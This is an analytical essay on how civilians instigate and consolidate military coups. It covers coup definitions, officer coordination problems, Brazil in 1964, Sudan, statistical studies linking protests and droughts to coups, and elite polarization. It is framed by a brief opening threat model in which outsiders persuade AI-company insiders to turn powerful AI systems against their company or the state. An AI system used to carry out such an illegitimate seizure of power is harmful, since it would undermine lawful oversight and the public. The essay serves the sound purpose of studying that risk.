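# Mass protest, polarization and civilian invitations to military intervention, and what they suggest about insiders at AI companies

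## How civilians take part in military coups

A military coup is an illegal seizure of government by people who already serve the state, usually soldiers. Coups ended over 61 percent of the democracies that fell between 1789 and 2008, according to Brookings' *When do militaries undermine democratization?* In most coups, some civilians asked officers to act, paid for the campaign that preceded the coup, or took jobs in the new government.

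The same possibility now arises in AI companies, where some employees have access to powerful systems that are becoming more powerful. Outsiders might persuade them to use that access against their company or the state, or might make such an act seem legitimate afterward. The longest record of outsiders asking well-placed insiders to break the rules concerns soldiers.

### What counts as a coup

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other members of the state apparatus to remove the sitting executive. Most statistical work on coups needs a definition that researchers can apply consistently, and this one is the most widely used.

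Each part of that definition excludes some events. When Nepalese police rebelled against their officers over bad food, it was a mutiny rather than a coup attempt because nobody challenged the prime minister. Plots and rumors don't count because a coup attempt must be overt. Powell and Thyne have a good reason for this requirement, since governments invent plots to justify repression. A Thai general bluntly advised the prime minister to resign during mass protests in 2008, but this was not a coup attempt because such pressure was legal. The definition does not require bloodshed.

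The requirement that a coup be carried out from within the state apparatus matters most here. A civilian who holds government office can lead a coup attempt, as Senegal's prime minister Mamadou Dia did in 1962, though he failed because he lacked support in the army. Foreigners can help, and the 1953 overthrow of Iran's government counts as a coup despite CIA involvement because Iranians carried it out. A crowd, a party or a businessman outside the state can fill a capital or storm a parliament, but this becomes a coup attempt only when someone inside the state tries to seize power.

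Powell and Thyne count a coup attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the plotters who sidelined Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed. They admit that the seven-day threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Success could instead be judged by whether the plotters got the government they wanted, but their aims are hard to establish because coup leaders nearly always profess to want democracy. The seven-day rule is easier to apply. When Powell and Thyne added an attempt in Niger on August 29, 2026 to their data, they said they would code its outcome within the week.

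In a revolution, the masses remove the leader. South Korean students rioted against President Syngman Rhee's government in 1960 and Rhee eventually resigned, but no one within the government had tried to seize power, so Powell and Thyne do not count the episode as a coup.

They also leave out self-coups, in which a leader already in office illegally seizes further power, typically from the courts or the legislature. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, verified 147 of these by elected and unelected leaders between 1950 and 2022. In a December 2024 article for Asia Times, John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright, who keep a rival dataset, counted 46 attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945. More than four in five succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coup attempts. Their most recent case failed. President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent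 troops to the National Assembly, but within hours the members present, including 18 from his own party, voted unanimously to end it. The leader of a self-coup already holds office, but still depends on the cooperation of soldiers and party colleagues.

Mass uprisings that end in a military takeover are hard to classify. When Egypt's army removed the president in 2013 after mass protests demanding that he go, some people called it a revolution because of the demonstrations, while others called it a coup because of who held power afterwards. Scholars were poorly prepared for this argument, since most of them treated coups and revolutions as separate events with separate causes. Koehler and Albrecht (2019) studied the overlap in *Revolutions and the Military* and found 77 mass uprisings against nondemocratic governments between 1945 and 2014, of which 22 ended in a coup. Senior officers led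 18 of the 22, whereas junior officers make most coup attempts in general. Koehler and Albrecht conclude that commanders in this position usually remove the ruler to preserve the rest of the political order, including their own place in it. The label "nondemocratic" is debatable for some of the 22, including Egypt in 2013 and Thailand in 2006, where the ousted leaders had won elections.

If soldiers illegally remove the executive, the event is by definition a coup, even if many people asked them to do it. It can also be an uprising, as in Sudan in 2019. Protesters there had been in the streets since December 2018 when officers toppled the dictator Omar al-Bashir in April. *When Civilian Protests Facilitate Coups d'Etat* (Ben Hammou, 2022) calls this a coup, even though continued pressure then forced the officers to share power with civilians. People argue over the label because calling an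 event a coup invites sanctions, while calling it a revolution helps make the soldiers' illegal act look legitimate.

### Why plotters need other people

A general who wants to remove a president needs many other officers to join him, or at least not resist. Each wants to act only if enough others will, but none can safely ask the others what they plan to do. The political scientist Naunihal Singh bases his theory of coups on this coordination problem in *Seizing Power*, which draws on coup attempts worldwide, hundreds of hours of interviews and a close study of seven attempts in Ghana. According to *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, a review in Good Authority, Singh argues that officers join the side they expect other officers to join. He rejects the views that a coup is a battle won by the stronger side or a kind of election won by the more popular side.

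Suppose a colonel would lose nine times as much by joining a coup that fails as he would gain by joining one that succeeds. He should join only if he thinks success is at least 90 percent likely. But success depends on how many other colonels decide to join, and they are making the same calculation. An officer corps that loathes the president can therefore stay obedient for years. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, models this problem formally. When a government has survived earlier attempts, everyone knows it is fairly strong, and officers may hold back however dissatisfied they become, because each expects the others to do the same. A plotter could break the deadlock by asking colleagues whether they would join, but the first one he asks may report him.

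According to Singh, successful plotters get round this by "making a fact". They persuade the rest of the army that the coup has already happened and that resistance is minor, often by seizing the main radio station and announcing it. The reviewer for Australian Outlook describes this as bluffing, which seems right, since the announcement may not be true until an hour after the plotters make it.

Civilians can help officers coordinate before any soldier moves. Everyone sees a huge demonstration against the president, and everyone knows that everyone else has seen it. An officer watching it may learn something about what his colleagues now think possible. Koehler and Albrecht add that during an uprising the security chiefs meet continuously in the crisis room, which gives the men who would have to coordinate a coup an innocent reason to talk all day. Whether protests actually raise the number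 of coups has to be tested statistically. In Singh's account, a crowd matters only insofar as it changes what officers expect of one another, so its size may not matter much.

After seizing power, plotters also have to staff the ministries and deal with the opposition, and most officers have no training for either. Democracies have often punished coup leaders by withholding recognition, aid or trade deals, although Chin and Wright think this norm has weakened. Outside powers also commonly demand a return to "civilian" rule, which a junta with civilian allies can satisfy at least formally.

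In October 2021 the Sudanese army, under General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, removed the civilians it had shared power with since 2019. It then relied on politicians from al-Bashir's old ruling party to support its government, according to Just Security's *Anti-Coup Strategies Should Address Civilian Coup Allies*. When the United Nations and two African organizations arranged talks on a new civilian-led government, only the army and its civilian allies came. Al-Burhan later announced that the army would leave the political process, but democracy groups replied that its allies would still take part and speak for it.

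### Instigation and consolidation

Salah Ben Hammou, who studies alliances between civilians and soldiers in coups, calls them civilian praetorianism, after the guard that installed and removed Roman emperors, and divides them by timing. Civilian instigation is what civilians do before a coup to bring it about, such as marching to demand one, approaching officers or offering money. Some political parties have even kept secret cells in the army. Civilian consolidation is what civilians do during and after a coup to make it last, such as rallying in support, taking up arms beside the soldiers or accepting ministerial posts.

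Civilians helped instigate the Sudanese coup of 2021. Days beforehand, former rebel groups and disgruntled members of the transitional government organized protests in Khartoum calling on the army to take power. Ben Hammou notes that much larger crowds then marched for civilian rule, but the army did what the smaller crowd had asked. The soldiers seem to have found the invitation they wanted rather than simply followed public opinion. Civilians can also help consolidate a coup. In 1969, Sudan's Communist Party used its ties in society to support a coup after the fact and help neutralize the opposition to it.

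Ben Hammou collected every successful military coup since 1950, using the seven-day rule, and found some type of civilian support at some stage in 189 of the 242, or 78 percent (*Civilian Support for Military Coups Isn’t a Bug — It’s a Feature*, Baker Institute, 2024). In most of the other 53, members of a ruling junta ousted their own leader, so soldiers already dominated politics and had less need of civilians. Coups with civilian support were the majority in every decade, and nearly all coups in the past two decades had it.

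A coup meets the low bar for inclusion if civilians helped instigate or consolidate it. A party that plotted for a year therefore counts the same as one that offered congratulations and cabinet candidates the morning after. Some civilian help with consolidation is surely a result of the coup's success, since people like to be on good terms with whoever now runs the country.

A bigger limitation is that the figures leave out failed coups. They therefore can't show whether civilian support makes a coup more likely to succeed, since failed attempts might have had just as much of it. Ben Hammou suspects that the omission makes civilian involvement look rarer than it is. He points to Benin, where in September 2024 the authorities detained a former sports minister and a businessman for allegedly trying to bribe members of the security services to stage a coup. He also thinks soldiers are unlikely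 even to attempt a coup unless they are confident of some civilian backing. That may well be true, but testing it would require data on more than successful coups.

Ben Hammou (2024), in *The Varieties of Civilian Praetorianism*, compares three Sudanese coups and finds that whether civilians instigate a coup or consolidate it depends on what they have to offer. People close to political power instigate coups, as in 1958, when the prime minister, Abdalla Khalil, worked through elite networks to help bring the army in. People with a broad following consolidate them, as the Communists did in 1969. The National Islamic Front, an Islamist party with both access and followers, did both in 1989. This is plausible, because civilians need to know generals to plot with them and need an organization to control the streets for them afterwards. But the finding rests on three coups in one country. The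 events of 2021 fit it only partly, because some of the instigators were members of the government but used a street protest to instigate the coup.

### The army as referee: Brazil in 1964

In some countries, asking the army to step in has been close to an accepted custom. The political scientist Alfred Stepan described this custom in Brazil in *The Military in Politics* (1971). Brazil's imperial constitution of 1824 gave the emperor a "moderating power" to arbitrate between the other branches of government. According to Codato's summary of the argument in *Os Militares como Árbitros da Nação (I)*, the armed forces informally took over this role under the republic.

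*Relações civis-militares no Brasil* (Mello, 2020) quotes the terms of the arrangement between civilians and officers. Every political group courts the officers. Civilians repeatedly call on them to moderate politics, which in practice means removing a president and handing power to other civilians, but consistently deny them the right to direct political change themselves. Civilian and military elites both believe that a brief intervention is legitimate and long military rule is not. The arrangement therefore requires officers to respect parliamentary politics and to think that they would govern worse than civilians.

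In 1955 some Brazilian officers tried to keep an elected president and vice president from taking office. The attempt failed largely because it would have put soldiers in government, and many of their colleagues still doubted that such a government could be legitimate. That year General Humberto Castelo Branco told the national war college that a military regime would "enter by force, maintain itself by force and leave by force".

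Brazilian critics think the referee comparison is too flattering to the army. João Quartim de Moraes, whose objections Mello sets out, thinks the model is too vague to test and the analogy is bad, because an emperor is one man and an army is a large, quarrelsome organization. The historian José Murilo de Carvalho argues that the army destabilized politics more than it stabilized it in the republic's first decades. He also describes a trap in which the army intervenes in the name of stability and each intervention makes it harder for democratic habits to take hold. These are fair objections to "moderator" as a description of what the army achieved, but they do less to weaken Stepan's observation that civilians kept calling on it.

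Brazilian civilians called on the army again in March 1964. President João Goulart had promised land reform and other sweeping changes, and conservatives who saw these as communist began a series of mass marches on March 19. The governors of several powerful states backed the conspirators. The United States had cut off support to Goulart's government while favoring opposition governors. The army moved against Goulart on March 31. On April 2 Congress declared the presidency vacant on the pretext that he had left the country. He was still in Brazil then, and also when the US government's congratulations arrived. On April 11 Congress elected a new president with 361 votes. In the terms used for Sudan, the marchers and governors instigated the coup, and Congress consolidated it.

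By custom the army should then have handed power to other civilians, but Castelo Branco became president instead. Two days before the vote that elected him, the military command had issued an Institutional Act declaring that the revolution legitimized itself and did not need Congress to do so. The command then stripped forty members of Congress of their seats and suspended the political rights of a hundred public figures for ten years.

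In *Os Militares na Política*, the Portuguese edition of his book, Stepan explains why Brazil's army kept power after the 1964 coup by treating it as part of a political system, changing when the rest of the system changes. Between 1961 and 1964, growth faltered, inflation climbed, and politicians on both the right and the left came to believe that the system no longer worked. Many civilians actively wanted a coup. But because politicians had stopped believing in the system's rules, the army could not simply enforce those rules and leave, and it had no obvious group of civilians to hand the country back to. Officers who had once doubted their fitness to govern now doubted the civilians more, and they kept the presidency until 1985.

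## What the data show about protests and coups

Coup attempts are more common during protests. Researchers have found this in several datasets covering different regions and periods, but they disagree about which protests matter and why. They have also had trouble showing that protests cause coups, since a failing government is likely to face both.

### How a crowd helps officers coordinate

*Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat* (Casper and Tyson 2014) offers a widely cited explanation. In its model, citizens decide whether to protest, and members of the elite, such as senior officers, decide whether to stage a coup. Both groups have a coordination problem, because acting alone is nearly as dangerous for a protester as for a plotter. Both are also trying to judge how well the ruler can withstand a challenge. Nobody can observe this directly, so each citizen and each officer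 has only a private impression.

Citizens who think the ruler is weak are more willing to protest, so turnout reflects many private impressions. An officer who sees an enormous crowd learns that thousands of people have concluded the ruler is weak, which he could never have found out by asking around. He may also learn whether the police can clear the streets.

Suppose each officer had learned this from a private letter instead. He would know that the ruler was weak, but not whether his colleagues had received letters too. When a crowd gathers outside the palace, he knows that they have seen it as well. He raises his estimate of the chance that others will join a coup, and he knows that they are doing the same. Casper and Tyson conclude that elites "overreact" to protest, in that they respond more strongly than the news about the ruler alone would justify. Each officer is still behaving sensibly,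 given what he expects of the others. By the same logic, a demonstration that hardly anyone attends should discourage plotters more than what it reveals about the ruler would justify.

This result belongs to a wider body of game theory. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a theory of why capitalism survives its crises, draws on that work to argue that a precise public signal does more to make a coordinated attack on a regime possible than its information content alone would explain. Its examples include the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig and the Friday prayer network of 1978–79. Even with such a signal, everyone may either join or stay home, depending on what they expect the others to do.

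A large protest may also alarm the ruler's supporters and lead them to organize. *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability* (Tyson and Smith 2016) models opponents who can attack a regime and adherents who can support it, with each group's behavior depending on what the other is likely to do. We therefore can't tell from theory alone whether a given protest helps or hurts a coup plotter.

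Casper and Tyson predicted from their model that protests should do more to bring about coups where the media are free, because officers all over the country will hear about the protests and know that everyone else has too. They compared countries and found that protests did have a larger effect on coups where the media were freer.

This is decent evidence for the mechanism, but countries with free media differ from others in many ways, and newspapers there probably report more of the protests that end up in the data. It is also in some tension with Gerling (2017), *Riots and the Window of Opportunity for Coup Plotters*, which found that urban protest in Africa raised coup risk less in countries that started out with more democratic institutions, and these presumably had freer media. A free press may also deter plotters. In the model in *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup*, a free press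 makes it easier for citizens to turn on a bad ruler, but it can also lead them to protest for a ruler's return after insiders have deposed him.

### A worked example

This example uses illustrative numbers and a much simpler setup than Casper and Tyson's. An officer gains 10 if he joins a coup that succeeds, loses 30 if he joins one that fails, and gets 0 if he stays out. If *p* is the chance of success, joining is worth 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 75 percent. More generally, someone who would gain *b* from success and lose *k* from failure does better by joining when *p* is above *k* / (*b* + *k*).

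Now suppose a crowd fills the capital. The government may hesitate to shoot officers whom much of the city supports, so the officer's loss from failure drops to 15. His threshold falls to 15/25, or 60 percent. The crowd also makes him think others are more likely to join. If this raises his estimate of the chance of success from 50 to 65 percent, he joins, with an expected gain of 1.25.

He needed both changes for his estimate to exceed his threshold. If the punishment had become milder but his estimate had stayed at 50 percent, he would still have been below his new threshold of 60. A rise in his estimate to 65 percent would not have been enough under the old threshold of 75. His colleagues are making similar calculations, so his new estimate may prove right simply because they have all revised theirs.

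The example doesn't explain where his estimate comes from. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) models this using the same payoffs. A coup succeeds if the share of people who join is at least as large as the government's strength, so a government with strength 0.3 falls if 30 percent join. Each potential plotter has a slightly inaccurate estimate of that strength and joins if the estimate is low enough.

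When private estimates are very accurate, an officer on the borderline between joining and staying out has no idea how many colleagues have more encouraging estimates than his, so he treats every share from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. If the coup needs 25 percent of officers, he sees a 75 percent chance that at least that many will join, which exactly meets his original threshold. The coup therefore succeeds against any government that 25 percent of officers could bring down, and fails against stronger ones. When the crowd cuts the loss from a failed coup to 15, the same reasoning raises that share to 40 percent. A government that would fall only if 30 percent of its officers rebelled is therefore safe without the crowd and falls with it, even though the crowd has only reduced the punishment for failure and has not made the government weaker.

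Real officers may not reason this way. Baker and colleagues note that laboratory experiments have given only limited support to this kind of solution, and that models in which people think just a few steps ahead about one another often fit better. But the basic arithmetic of the threshold doesn't depend on officers reasoning this way.

### Which protests matter

Johnson and Thyne (2018), in *Squeaky Wheels and Troop Loyalty*, studied coups using data on individual protest events, whereas earlier researchers had mostly used yearly totals. This let them examine where protests happened and whether they were violent. Their sample is worldwide and runs from 1951 to 2005. They expected protests near the capital and nonviolent protests to matter most, and found strong support for both.

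The effects are large in relative terms. The study's sample includes 403 coup attempts in 150 countries, according to *How Domestic Protests Influence Coups*, a summary by Peace Science Digest. Protests near the capital raised the likelihood of a coup by nearly 250 percent, while protests elsewhere raised it slightly. Nonviolent protests raised it by nearly 75 percent and violent ones by 13 percent.

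The risk of a coup is 1.75 times the baseline during nonviolent protests and 1.13 times the baseline during violent ones, so it is about 55 percent higher during nonviolent protests. The Digest's conclusion that nonviolent protests are almost six times as effective is misleading because it compares only the increases over the baseline, which are 75 percent and 13 percent.

Like Casper and Tyson, Johnson and Thyne think protests make it easier for plotters to coordinate. They add that protests make a government look illegitimate, which makes foreign governments less likely to punish whoever removes it. That is one reason to expect nonviolence to matter, because officers who step in alongside a peaceful crowd can say they were answering the people, whereas stepping in to end a riot looks like seizing power.

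Yukawa, Hidaka and colleagues (2022), in *Coup d'état and a democratic signal*, think this foreign audience explains most of the pattern. International opinion turned against coups after the Cold War, so plotters had to present themselves as democrats. Acting during peaceful protests made this convincing because it suggested that the new rulers would not be extreme and would keep order, whereas acting during violent protests did not. The statistical results fit this argument, since only nonviolent protests after the Cold War meaningfully prompted coup attempts. Yukawa and colleagues also apply the argument to Egypt in 2011.

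An army fighting insurgents may see a crowd very differently. Gläßel, González and Scharpf (2020), in *Grist to the mill of subversion*, studied coup attempts during 146 counterinsurgencies between 1950 and 2005, treating strikes, demonstrations, riots and guerrilla attacks separately. Only strikes clearly raised the risk of a coup attempt. The estimated chance of an attempt was 6.7 percent in a year without strikes and 46.2 percent in a year with five. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13.4 to 81.3 percent, but its lower bound is still above the upper bound for a year without strikes.

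Gläßel and colleagues argue that officers in these wars see both strikes and demonstrations as evidence that the enemy is winning over the population, and so want a tougher government. But plotters also need allies, and strikes help them find some among business owners, who lose money from strikes in a way they don't from student marches. Guerrilla attacks and riots don't have the same effect because soldiers expect violence from insurgents, are trained to deal with it, and often take it as a sign that the enemy is getting desperate.

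Argentina is the main example. General strikes spread in 1975 while the army was fighting two guerrilla groups, and many officers believed, on unclear evidence, that the guerrillas were behind the strikes. Officers and businessmen began meeting regularly in the offices of Jaime Perriaux, the director of Citroën, where they discussed who would be in the next government and what it would do about the unions. The army took power in March 1976. In Venezuela in the 1960s, workers ignored insurgents' calls to strike. Businessmen had little reason to want a coup, and the few military revolts failed. But Venezuela's government had also improved soldiers' conditions, so strikes were not the only difference between the two countries.

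The businessmen in Argentina were instigating a coup. The strikers were not, and they were among its intended victims.

Differences in setting explain much of the disagreement among these studies. When Gläßel and colleagues extended their analysis to all countries, they found that in peacetime every kind of unrest had a modest association with coups, and they could not distinguish the effect of strikes from the others. So their finding about strikes applies to armies at war with insurgents. It also fits reasonably well with what Yukawa and colleagues found. During the Cold War, strikes frightened officers and businessmen who were worried about communism. Later, when plotters needed to satisfy foreign democracies, peaceful crowds became more useful to them.

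Johnson and Thyne's results are harder to fit into this account. They found a substantial effect of nonviolent protest, even though much of their period falls within the Cold War, when coup attempts were more frequent. If Yukawa and colleagues are right, that finding should be an average of a large effect after the Cold War and almost none during it. This is possible, but the two teams may also have counted protests differently.

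All of these researchers classify protests by form, place or period, rather than by what the protesters wanted. Their figures therefore combine protests calling on the army to act with protests over the price of bread. The figures are evidence about protest as a public signal, and only indirect evidence about civilians asking soldiers for a coup.

### Testing for cause with droughts

Coups could be more common in years with protests than in years without them even if protests don't cause coups. People who expect a coup may protest because the government looks vulnerable, or to defend it. Or a government may be so unpopular and badly run that it provokes citizens and officers independently.

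To check which came first, Gläßel and colleagues charted strikes and demonstrations in the ten weeks before and after coup attempts between 1990 and 2017. Strikes rose before coup attempts and stayed low afterward. Demonstrations were more common after coup attempts than before them, so some of the association between demonstrations and coups may well exist because coup attempts lead to demonstrations. The timing of strikes suggests that the same isn't true of them, but it isn't conclusive. Workers may strike because they already expect a coup, and strikes may stay low afterward because soldiers have banned them.

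Other researchers have tried statistical corrections. Casper and Tyson estimated protests and coups jointly, and Johnson and Thyne used monthly data, which makes it easier to tell which came first. Gerling argues that neither approach accounts for hidden changes over time, such as a government steadily losing control, that could produce both protests and coups.

Her own solution was to look for protests unrelated to the government's prospects. In much of Africa, a drought ruins harvests and may drive up food prices in cities, where people then protest. Plotters can't cause a drought, so if drought affects coups only by causing protests, any rise in coup attempts during droughts must be due to the protests. Economists call a variable used in this way an instrument.

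Gerling applied the method to 39 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from 1990 to 2007. She counted a year as a drought if average rainfall was below about 459 millimeters, the cutoff for the driest fifth of her sample. She measured protest as the total days of demonstrations, strikes, riots and certain kinds of militia violence in densely populated areas, on a logarithmic scale. She first estimated how much urban protest the droughts produced, and then tested whether this drought-driven part of protest predicted coup attempts. In both steps, she compared each country with itself in other years.

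In Western Africa, a drought led to about two more weeks of urban protest, which raised the chance of a coup attempt that year by 5.49 percentage points. Only 5.6 percent of the country-years in the sample had at least one attempt, so the risk roughly doubled, to about 11 percent.

That figure applies only to Western Africa. Droughts produced far less protest in the other three regions, and Gerling's estimates imply a rise of less than one percentage point in each. The Western African figure is also imprecise, with a rough 95 percent confidence interval of about zero to 11 points.

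More seriously, drought may lead to coups in ways other than by causing protests. It can shrink the economy and the government's budget, leaving less money to keep soldiers loyal. It can also make food expensive for soldiers. If any of this leads to coups, Gerling's method wrongly attributes that effect to protests.

In reply, Gerling controls for economic growth and finds that droughts did not noticeably affect growth in her sample. She also argues that elites are less exposed to bad harvests because they usually control the income from oil, gas or minerals. That may be true of generals, but they need lower-ranking officers to go along with a coup, and those officers have to buy food for their families.

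Her instruments also passed a standard validity test, which checks whether different instruments produce conflicting estimates. Most of hers are the same drought measure applied to different regions, so if drought is flawed as an instrument in the same way everywhere, the test may well fail to detect it.

Gerling uses the same rainfall threshold for every country, so a very dry country can be in "drought" almost every year. Such a country adds little to the estimate, because the method depends on changes over time. When Gerling left out periods of civil war, the estimated effect of protest fell by about two fifths and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, although she reads this result as supporting her hypothesis.

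Using a second coup dataset, she found that protests raised the number of failed coup attempts but had no clear effect on successful ones. Powell and Thyne's data gave weaker support for the same pattern. She suggests that protests may lead elites to overestimate how vulnerable the government is, and that people who dislike the government may still not welcome the plotters. Elites who attempted a coup because of that overestimate would be overreacting in the ordinary sense of the word. Her finding conflicts with earlier work by Jonathan Powell, who found that popular revolts made coup attempts more likely to succeed, so it remains unclear whether protests help or hurt a coup's chances.

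The effect also varied with the kind of regime. In countries that began the period under military rule, protest was associated with more coup attempts. In civilian dictatorships it had no significant link to coup attempts, which Gerling attributes to ruling parties that make it harder for rivals to break away. In monarchies protest was associated with fewer attempts, perhaps because a royal family unites when protesters threaten all its members. But monarchies account for only about 18 of the 682 country-years.

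### Coups to prevent a revolution

Officers may also respond to a crowd because they fear it. If they think the protests will grow into a revolution, they can remove the ruler to save the rest of the regime. Dorsch and Maarek (2015) model this idea formally in *Rent seeking, revolutionary threat and coups in non-democracies*.

In the model, a ruler keeps the elite loyal by diverting money from the economy to them. Some rulers do this with less damage than others, but citizens can't tell which kind they have, so they judge by the economy. After a bad enough year, they conclude that their ruler is probably one of the more damaging ones and prepare to revolt. A revolution would bring democracy and end the elite's income.

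A coup can prevent this by giving citizens a ruler they know nothing about. Suppose citizens think an unknown ruler has a 50 percent chance of being one of the better ones, and will revolt if they put the chance below 40 percent. A disastrous harvest lowers their estimate for the current ruler to 20 percent. If the elite replaces him with one of its own members, the estimate returns to 50 percent and the citizens don't revolt, even though nothing else about the regime has changed.

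Dorsch and Maarek also tested this with drought data, in 38 African countries between 1991 and 2007. A typical increase in rioting (one standard deviation) raised the chance of a coup attempt by about 12 percentage points, from a base of 7 percent. That was nearly three times the effect they found without using drought as an instrument. They think the simpler method understates the effect of riots, but the larger estimate would also be inflated if drought leads to coups in other ways. Gerling, who used almost the same countries and years and similar measures of drought and unrest, found nearly the same effect with and without the instrument. The estimated size of the effect therefore depends a lot on how researchers set up the analysis.

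These results can't show that coups are preemptive, because Casper and Tyson's model also predicts more coup attempts when riots increase. The media-freedom result doesn't distinguish between the explanations either. A free press helps officers learn what other officers have seen, but it helps revolutionaries in the same way, which could make a preemptive coup more urgent.

Koehler and Albrecht's finding that senior commanders led most of the coups during mass uprisings suggests that they acted to preempt a revolution, since they had the most to lose from one. Gerling's finding of an increase in failed coups seems to fit a different explanation better, in which some officers see the crowd and wrongly expect their colleagues to join them. If the elite were a single actor that had no trouble agreeing on a coup, as Dorsch and Maarek assume, coups set off by protest should usually succeed.

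Each explanation is probably true of some coups, and one officer may have both motives. Neither explanation requires protesters to ask for a coup or to approve of the one that happens.

### How likely a coup is during protests

Coup attempts are rare, so even a large relative increase leaves the absolute risk low. Johnson and Thyne's data include 403 attempts in 150 countries over 55 years, which is roughly five per hundred country-years, or about 0.4 per hundred country-months. The true rate is a little higher because many of those countries did not exist for the whole period. A 250 percent increase would raise the monthly risk from about 0.4 percent to 1.4 percent, or about one coup attempt for every 70 months of protest near a country's capital.

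Gerling's estimate also implies that, even if drought doubles the risk of a coup attempt in Western Africa, about 89 of every 100 drought years have none. Very few big protests are followed by a coup.

Coups have also become less frequent. Powell and Thyne counted almost three dozen worldwide in the decade to 2010. Baker and colleagues find that attempts have declined over the long run, but the share that succeed has stayed fairly stable. The decline could reflect stronger governments, smaller rewards for overthrowing them, or changes in what plotters know about each other. Baker and colleagues' model treats how much people would gain from a coup and how feasible it is as separate factors, which should help to distinguish these explanations. The same distinction would be useful for studying protests, since a crowd could affect either factor.

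The risk also varies widely from country to country. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* analyzed 150 countries over four decades and found that the strongest predictor was how much influence the military already had in government. This was more than six times as important as the next factor. A coup within the past five years was associated with an increase of about 10 percentage points in predicted risk, nearly twice the effect Gerling attributes to the protest brought on by a drought in Western Africa. Where the army stays out of politics, the starting risk is close to zero, so it would remain low even if it doubled.

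## Why polarized civilians turn to soldiers

A politician who calls in the army may lose power to it. According to an essay in Jadaliyya on the civilians behind Middle Eastern coups, Egypt's Muslim Brotherhood cooperated with the Free Officers before the officers took power in 1952, but one of them, Gamal Abdel Nasser, then kept power for himself. In Syria, the civilian leaders of the Ba'th Party approved when the party's officers seized power in March 1963. The party's civilians and soldiers then fought for control until Hafez al-Assad, an air force officer, won.

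Scholars of civil–military relations generally assume that politicians want to control the army, so it is puzzling that so many have invited it in.

### Recruiting officers in Iraq and Syria

Kinney (2019), in *Politicians at Arms*, argues that politicians don't usually want soldiers in government, but some would rather have soldiers than their civilian rivals. Kinney draws on British Foreign Office documents, Arabic memoirs and data on how democratic each country was.

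Kinney studied Iraq in 1936 and Syria in 1951. Politics in both countries had polarized into hostile camps that each considered rule by the other intolerable. The politicians who turned to the army also had no prospect of beating their rivals in a free and fair election, so they recruited officers who agreed with them.

In Syria the recruiter was Akram al-Hawrani, a socialist who championed the rural poor. In 1951 he helped Colonel Adib al-Shishakli overthrow the prime minister, Ma'aruf Dawalibi. His ties to the army were ideological. He had followers in the Homs Military Academy, and the Jadaliyya essay describes Syrian officers of the period as party members first and soldiers second. Kinney's dissertation (2018) says other radical Syrian politicians also built a following in the army through its academies. Shared beliefs probably made it easier to coordinate too, since an officer is less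 likely to report a plotter from his own movement.

Kinney argues that recruitment changes how soldiers see their opportunities, because an officer approached by a politician learns that part of the political class will accept a coup and may help run the country afterwards. Recruitment also makes it harder to get the army out of politics later, because civilians can't unite against its influence while some of them benefit from it. The Jadaliyya essay credits Hawrani with orchestrating six coups between 1949 and 1954. By 1963, people in Damascus were telling a joke about a soldier who arrives at the Foreign Ministry to carry out a coup and is sent to the back of the queue by an official.

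Turkey is a useful comparison because the same politician gave different answers at different times. In the 1940s and 1950s, military plotters sought the support of the Republican People's Party, and its leader, İsmet İnönü, turned them down. He began to consider military intervention only in 1959–60, when his party had come to prefer it to continued rule by the increasingly autocratic Democratic Party. In public he spoke in favor of a "revolution" but never a coup. In April 1960, however, he privately told a group of retired officers that it was up to them and the army to protect Turkish society. The army took power the next month.

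İnönü's change of mind fits Kinney's argument well, but all these examples come from countries where a coup took place. Many politicians have loathed their rivals and had little hope of beating them, but never asked the army to intervene. Kinney's cases show how polarization can lead to a coup, but not how often it does.

### Weighing a rival against the army

A hypothetical example helps explain why Kinney's two conditions matter together. A politician values government by his own party at 100 and government by the army at 20. He thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the officers will hand power to his party after a coup and a 70 percent chance that they will keep it. Leaving aside the risk of failure, a coup is worth 44 to him on average.

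If he values rule by his rivals at 60, he does better to leave them in office, even if he can never win an election. If he values it at 0, he should wait for the next election if his chance of winning is above 44 percent, and otherwise he prefers the coup. Polarization makes his rivals' rule look worse to him, and rigged or hopeless elections take away his other route to power.

His willingness to back a coup also depends on whether he trusts the army to hand back power. In Brazil before 1964, custom required officers to return power to civilians quickly. If that custom raises his estimate of his party's chance of governing after a coup from 30 to 80 percent, a coup is worth 84 to him. Even the politician who values his rivals' rule at 60 now prefers a coup, unless he has more than a 60 percent chance of winning the election. It therefore takes much less polarization to make a coup attractive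 where people trust the army to leave. In 1964, Brazil's politicians overestimated their parties' chances of governing after the coup.

### Polarization and the collapse of democracies

Hawrani and İnönü were party leaders, so their hostility to their rivals is an example of elite polarization, which is polarization among politicians and other powerful people. Mass polarization is polarization among ordinary citizens. Each can increase the other, but a country can have one without much of the other, and elite polarization alone can lead a politician to seek help from sympathetic officers. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo argued that elite polarization, rather than mass polarization, destroyed democracies in interwar Europe and Cold War Latin America.

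Kaftan and Bormann (2025), in *Polarization, Fragmentation, and Democratic Deconsolidation in Interwar Europe*, tested the effect of elite polarization statistically. They collected data on 130 elections in 25 European democracies between 1919 and 1939, and coded 417 parties and alliances on economic policy, regional autonomy, hostility to minorities, rural interests and opposition to parliamentary democracy. They measured polarization in each election as the distance between the two parties furthest apart across all five issues.

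They also measured how many parties mattered, using the "effective number of parties," which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of the parties' seat shares. Two equal parties give a value of 2. If one party has 90 percent of the seats and another has 10, the value is only about 1.2, because squaring the shares gives the smaller party little weight.

Kaftan and Bormann then compared both measures with each country's electoral democracy score (from 0 to 1) in the following year. They adjusted for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected all of Europe in the same year.

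When they assumed that each increase in polarization had the same effect, more polarized elections led, if anything, to slightly higher democracy scores. But the relationship was curved and depended on the number of parties. In systems with close to two parties, democracy scores were lower after elections with very high or very low polarization than after moderately polarized ones. With six effective parties, polarization made little difference. Their estimates imply that the curve flattens at about four and a half parties.

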